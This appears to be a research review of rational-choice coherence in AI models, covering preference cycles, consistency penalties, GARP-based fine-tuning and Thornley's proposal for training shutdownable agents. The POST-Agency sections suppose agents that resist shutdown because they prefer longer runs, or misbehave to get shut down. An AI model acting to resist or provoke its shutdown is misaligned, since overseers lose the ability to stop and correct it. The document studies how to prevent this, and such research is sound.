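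For a single pass-or-fail test, the random share of the error equals the pass rate. If a model passes with probability p, its squared bias is (1 − p)², its variance is p(1 − p), and its total error is 1 − p, so the variance divided by the total is p. A model that improves from passing 20% of the time to 80% therefore becomes four times as "incoherent" on this measure. The measure describes the errors that remain, so it is a poor guide to how orderly the model's behaviour is as a whole.

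A preference cycle is a different kind of incoherence from variance. A model that makes the same cyclic choices every time has no variance, while a model with a single ranking and many random mistakes has a lot. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging repeated answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, but averaging would leave the first model's cycle intact.

Error-incoherence can also be measured only on questions that have a correct answer, and whether a model should prefer a kayak to a carbon tax has none. So Hägele and colleagues' results don't contradict Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models have fewer preference cycles. A larger model could rank outcomes more consistently while a larger share of its remaining mistakes on hard problems is random.

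## Can training install or weaken rational-choice structure on purpose?

Developers train most language models to be helpful, not to have consistent preferences, and researchers then measure whatever preferences result. But some researchers choose what a model should prefer and train it accordingly. Buchanan and Foster gave a model a new attitude to risk, and Mazeika and colleagues trained one on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Other researchers don't choose what the model should prefer, but try to make its preferences more consistent, or to make them incomplete.

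### Penalties that need no right answers

A representation theorem, such as Afriat's theorem about GARP, proves that an agent's choices meet certain conditions if and only if some objective, such as a utility function, explains them. Andrews proposes using these theorems in training. A developer would generate many choice problems, collect the model's answers, and penalise the model according to how far the answers fall short of the conditions. The penalty depends only on how consistent the answers are with one another, so nobody has to decide which answers are right.

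For purchases, the penalty is 1 − CCEI. In the earlier example, an agent has $10 to spend, first when apples cost $1 and oranges $2, then when the prices are reversed. Each time, it buys 2 of the cheaper fruit and 4 of the dearer one, for a CCEI of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.2. If it instead buys x of the cheaper fruit, it can afford (10 − x)/2 of the dearer one, and the bundle it buys under the other budget costs 5 + 1.5x at the current prices. The penalty is therefore

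1 − (5 + 1.5x)/10

until it reaches zero at x = 3⅓. Buying 3 of the cheaper fruit lowers the penalty to 0.05, so training can reduce it gradually. Beyond 3⅓ the penalty stays at zero. A model that splits its money equally and one that spends everything on the cheaper fruit both pass, because the penalty favours consistency without favouring any particular preference. Andrews stresses that a model could have no penalty and still have a terrible objective.

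Andrews also describes a penalty for inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance. A trader could sell it two tickets for 30 cents each, one paying 50 cents if it rains and the other paying 50 cents if it doesn't. The trader collects 60 cents and pays out 50 whatever the weather, for a guaranteed profit of 10 cents. The penalty is that profit divided by the total stakes of one dollar, or 0.1.

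Another penalty covers beliefs and preferences together. Suppose one asset pays out if it rains and another if it stays dry. At $2 for the rain asset and $1 for the dry one, a model with $10 buys 3.5 units of the rain asset and 3 of the dry one. When both cost $1, it buys 4 and 6. These purchases satisfy GARP. But for an agent that values each extra dollar no more than the last, the first purchase makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. The second makes sense only if rain is no more likely than dry weather.

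Since GPT-3.5's consistency fell sharply when researchers reworded the prices, Andrews suggests describing each problem in several ways and penalising inconsistencies between the answers.

The proposal includes no training experiments, and a penalty may not remove every violation. One of Buchanan and Foster's models still violated transitivity after training that penalised cycles. Consistency can also improve without a penalty. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues that rewarded models for forecasting events correctly, after which related forecasts contradicted one another less often. The true probabilities of events are consistent, so a model that learns them becomes consistent too, much as the networks choosing between juices acquired a ranking from their reward.

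### Learning from consistent shoppers

In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) build consistency into the training data instead. They object that a penalty like Andrews's could disturb training in unexpected ways and requires choosing a weight, and that the CCEI is sensitive to test design.

Aguiar and Kashaev fine-tuned Chronos-2, Amazon's transformer for forecasting series of numbers, on the choice histories of 40,000 simulated shoppers. These came from a set of 50,000 shoppers, who each made 50 choices among three goods at changing prices. For each choice, a program drew an affordable bundle at random and kept it only if the shopper's whole history still satisfied GARP.

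They tested it on 154 real people who had divided a budget among three assets 50 times. The model received a person's first 35 choices and all the prices, and forecast what the person chose next. The table gives the average distance between the forecast and actual bundles:

| Choices forecast | Random affordable bundle | Original Chronos-2 | Fine-tuned Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.48 | 20.53 | 14.09 |
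| 5 | 29.98 | 16.97 | 14.04 |
| 10 | 29.75 | 16.83 | 13.92 |
| 15 | 29.95 | 17.29 | 14.23 |

Fine-tuning reduced forecast error by 31% for a single choice and by 17% to 18% for longer forecasts. When the model forecast ten choices, fine-tuning improved the forecasts for 121 people and worsened them for 33. Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP, so training on perfectly consistent shoppers helped the model forecast people who were only roughly consistent.

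But the consistency of the imaginary shoppers may not explain the improvement. Their histories also showed that purchases always use up the budget and that a given sum buys less of a good when its price rises. The original model had no fine-tuning on tasks like this. Isolating the effect of consistency would require fine-tuning another copy on random purchases generated without the GARP check.

Better forecasts also don't show that Chronos-2 has consistent preferences, because it predicts other people's purchases and makes no choices of its own. A perfect forecast for someone with cyclic preferences would include the cycle. Aguiar and Kashaev suggest checking whether the model's forecasts satisfy GARP, but they don't report a result, and the check would still only test the model's predictions about shoppers.

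### Preferences only between runs of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. An agent that prefers longer runs might resist shutdown, and one that prefers shorter runs might misbehave to get itself shut down. An agent trained as proposed might prefer collecting two coins in a long run to collecting one coin in a long run, but have no preference between either of these and collecting one coin in a short run.

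This is a preferential gap, like the one between teaching and nursing, so no utility function can represent the agent's preferences. The agent's gap is meant to be much wider, though, because no number of coins should make it prefer one length to another, whereas a large enough bonus would persuade most people to teach.

Ordinary training by reward tends to produce complete preferences. Thornley defines a preference as reliably choosing one option over another, and a lack of preference as choosing between them at random. If an agent can always observe its situation fully, at least one of the policies that earn the most reward never chooses at random. A fully trained agent may therefore make the same choice every time, which would give it complete preferences on Thornley's definition.

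To train an agent to choose at random, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, group episodes into a series and reduce the reward for repeating a length. The reward for collecting a coin is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, i is the episode number, k is the number of possible lengths, and N is how many times the agent has already chosen this length in the series. The constant λ is 0.9 in most of the experiments. The agent can't tell which episode it is in or remember its earlier choices.

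Suppose a series has two episodes and two possible lengths, and the agent always collects the best coin, so that c/m = 1. It earns a reward of 0.9^0 = 1 in the first episode. In the second, it earns 0.9^0.5 = 0.949 if it repeats the length and 0.9^(−0.5) = 1.054 if it switches. The totals are 1.949 for repeating and 2.054 for switching.

The agent would do best by switching every time, but it can't, because both episodes look the same to it. It can only choose the long run with some probability p in each episode, which produces one run of each length with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest when p is 0.5, which gives an average total of 2.001. Taking the best reachable coin still matters, because a coin worth 1 instead of 3 cuts the reward for that episode by two-thirds. Thornley and colleagues prove that, for any series of more than one episode, a policy that maximises reward splits its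 choices evenly between lengths and collects as much as possible in each.

### Coins and a shutdown button

They tested the rule in nine gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves one square at a time. In their main example, an episode ends after four moves, or after eight if the agent steps on a button. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short episode and 3 in a long one.

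Thornley and colleagues measured two things. Usefulness is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length:

neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

With two lengths, neutrality is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. They trained ten agents with each reward:

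| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Reduced for repeated lengths | 0.995 | 0.900 |

Agents with the ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button and took the coin worth 3. The other agents pressed it about half the time, taking the coin worth 3 when they did and the coin worth 2 when they didn't. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

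The usefulness scores understate how much coin value the agents gave up. Choosing at random between coins worth 2 and 3 yields 2.5 on average, about 17% less than always taking the better one. The scores miss this loss because they compare each coin only with others available in a run of the same length. Thornley and colleagues chose this measure because an agent can collect the most coins overall only by always choosing the long run.

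These were also very simple agents. Each one was a table of action probabilities, not a neural network, and trained in a single gridworld.

### A gap, a tie or a taste for variety?

Choosing at random between two lengths could also mean that the agent is indifferent between them. Thornley and colleagues reply that an indifferent agent would come to prefer one option if that option improved. In one gridworld, agents chose at random between a short run and a long run that each offered a coin worth 1. In another, they chose at random between a short run with a coin worth 1 and a long run with a coin worth 2, even though they reliably chose a coin worth 2 over a coin worth 1 when both came with a long run.

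But different agents made these choices, so no single agent showed the whole pattern. Thornley and colleagues expect that one agent trained in both gridworlds would show it.

Even then, the argument depends on treating a long run with a coin worth 1 as the same option in both gridworlds. The reward for that run differs between them, because each coin's value is divided by the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The coin earns the full reward when it is the best available, but only half when the agent could reach a coin worth 2. If the description of each option included the best available coin, a utility function could fit all these choices, with ties between the lengths.

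Another experiment left out this division and varied one coin's value while the other stayed at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so the agents chose the more valuable coin less than 89% of the time. Thornley and colleagues count this as a lack of preference because the agents didn't choose the same length every time. Under the utility models in earlier sections, a split close to 89–11 would count as a clear preference with some noise.

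The reward rule also suggests a preference for variety. With λ at 0.9, once an agent has chosen one length 22 more times than the other, a coin worth 10 at that length earns less than a coin worth 1 at the other. The designers have in effect set how many coins variety is worth. The agents can't act on this tradeoff across episodes because they don't know what they chose before. An agent that could remember its choices could earn more by alternating between lengths, which would make each choice predictable.

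Thornley and colleagues reply that they use "preference" only as shorthand for behaviour, and that behaviour is what matters for shutdown. They ultimately need an agent that won't give anything up to change its chances of a long or short run. An agent with a taste for variety might give something up to get a short run after several long ones. They plan to train agents in ordinary gridworlds and test them in ones where, for example, the button works only some of the time, to see whether choosing at random in training leads to the behaviour they want.

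### Does removing completeness put transitivity at risk?

An agent can have preferential gaps without having cycles, but gaps make one sensible-looking rule dangerous. Suppose an agent prefers more money when two runs have the same length, and has no preference between runs of different lengths. A coin toss decides the outcome of each of these lotteries:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
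| A | $2, short run | $1, long run |
| B | $1, short run | $2, short run |
| C | $2, long run | $1, short run |
| D | $1, long run | $2, long run |

The agent might prefer one lottery to another if it prefers the result on one side of the coin and has no preference on the other. It would then prefer A to B because of heads, B to C because of tails, C to D because of heads, and D to A because of tails. These preferences form a cycle, although the agent's preferences between the individual runs contain none.

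Thornley and colleagues construct a similar cycle from six lotteries. They conclude that, given a further condition that rules out arbitrary exceptions, an agent without cycles must lack a preference between any two lotteries whose possible lengths overlap only partly. Their argument assumes that capable agents will avoid cycles because cycles interfere with pursuing goals. This is more plausible than assuming that they will avoid gaps in their preferences, since an agent can protect itself from money pumps that exploit gaps by sticking to a plan, as the dispute over coherence showed. But the gridworlds contained no lotteries like these, so the experiments don't show whether training that removes completeness leaves transitivity intact.

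### Training on preferences that may cycle

Developers can also train models with methods that don't assume transitivity, such as the one in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). In March 2026, Rawat noted that no study had run GARP or similar tests on language models trained this way, and that still appears to be true in October 2026. In May, Huang and colleagues proposed another method that allows cyclic preferences. In September, Chawla and colleagues tested seven models for violations of transitivity, but they didn't compare models trained with different objectives.

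The result of such a test isn't obvious. For the three raters whose majority preferences form a cycle, the Nash solution is a three-way tie, so training on cyclic preferences doesn't necessarily give a model cyclic preferences. But if the training included separate questions about each pair, the best answers would follow the majority and form a cycle, as they could with an ordinary reward model.

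For a fair comparison, researchers would train copies of one base model on the same human judgements, using an ordinary reward model for some and a method that allows cyclic preferences for others. They could then give every copy the same forced pairwise choices and budgets, including options that never appeared in training.
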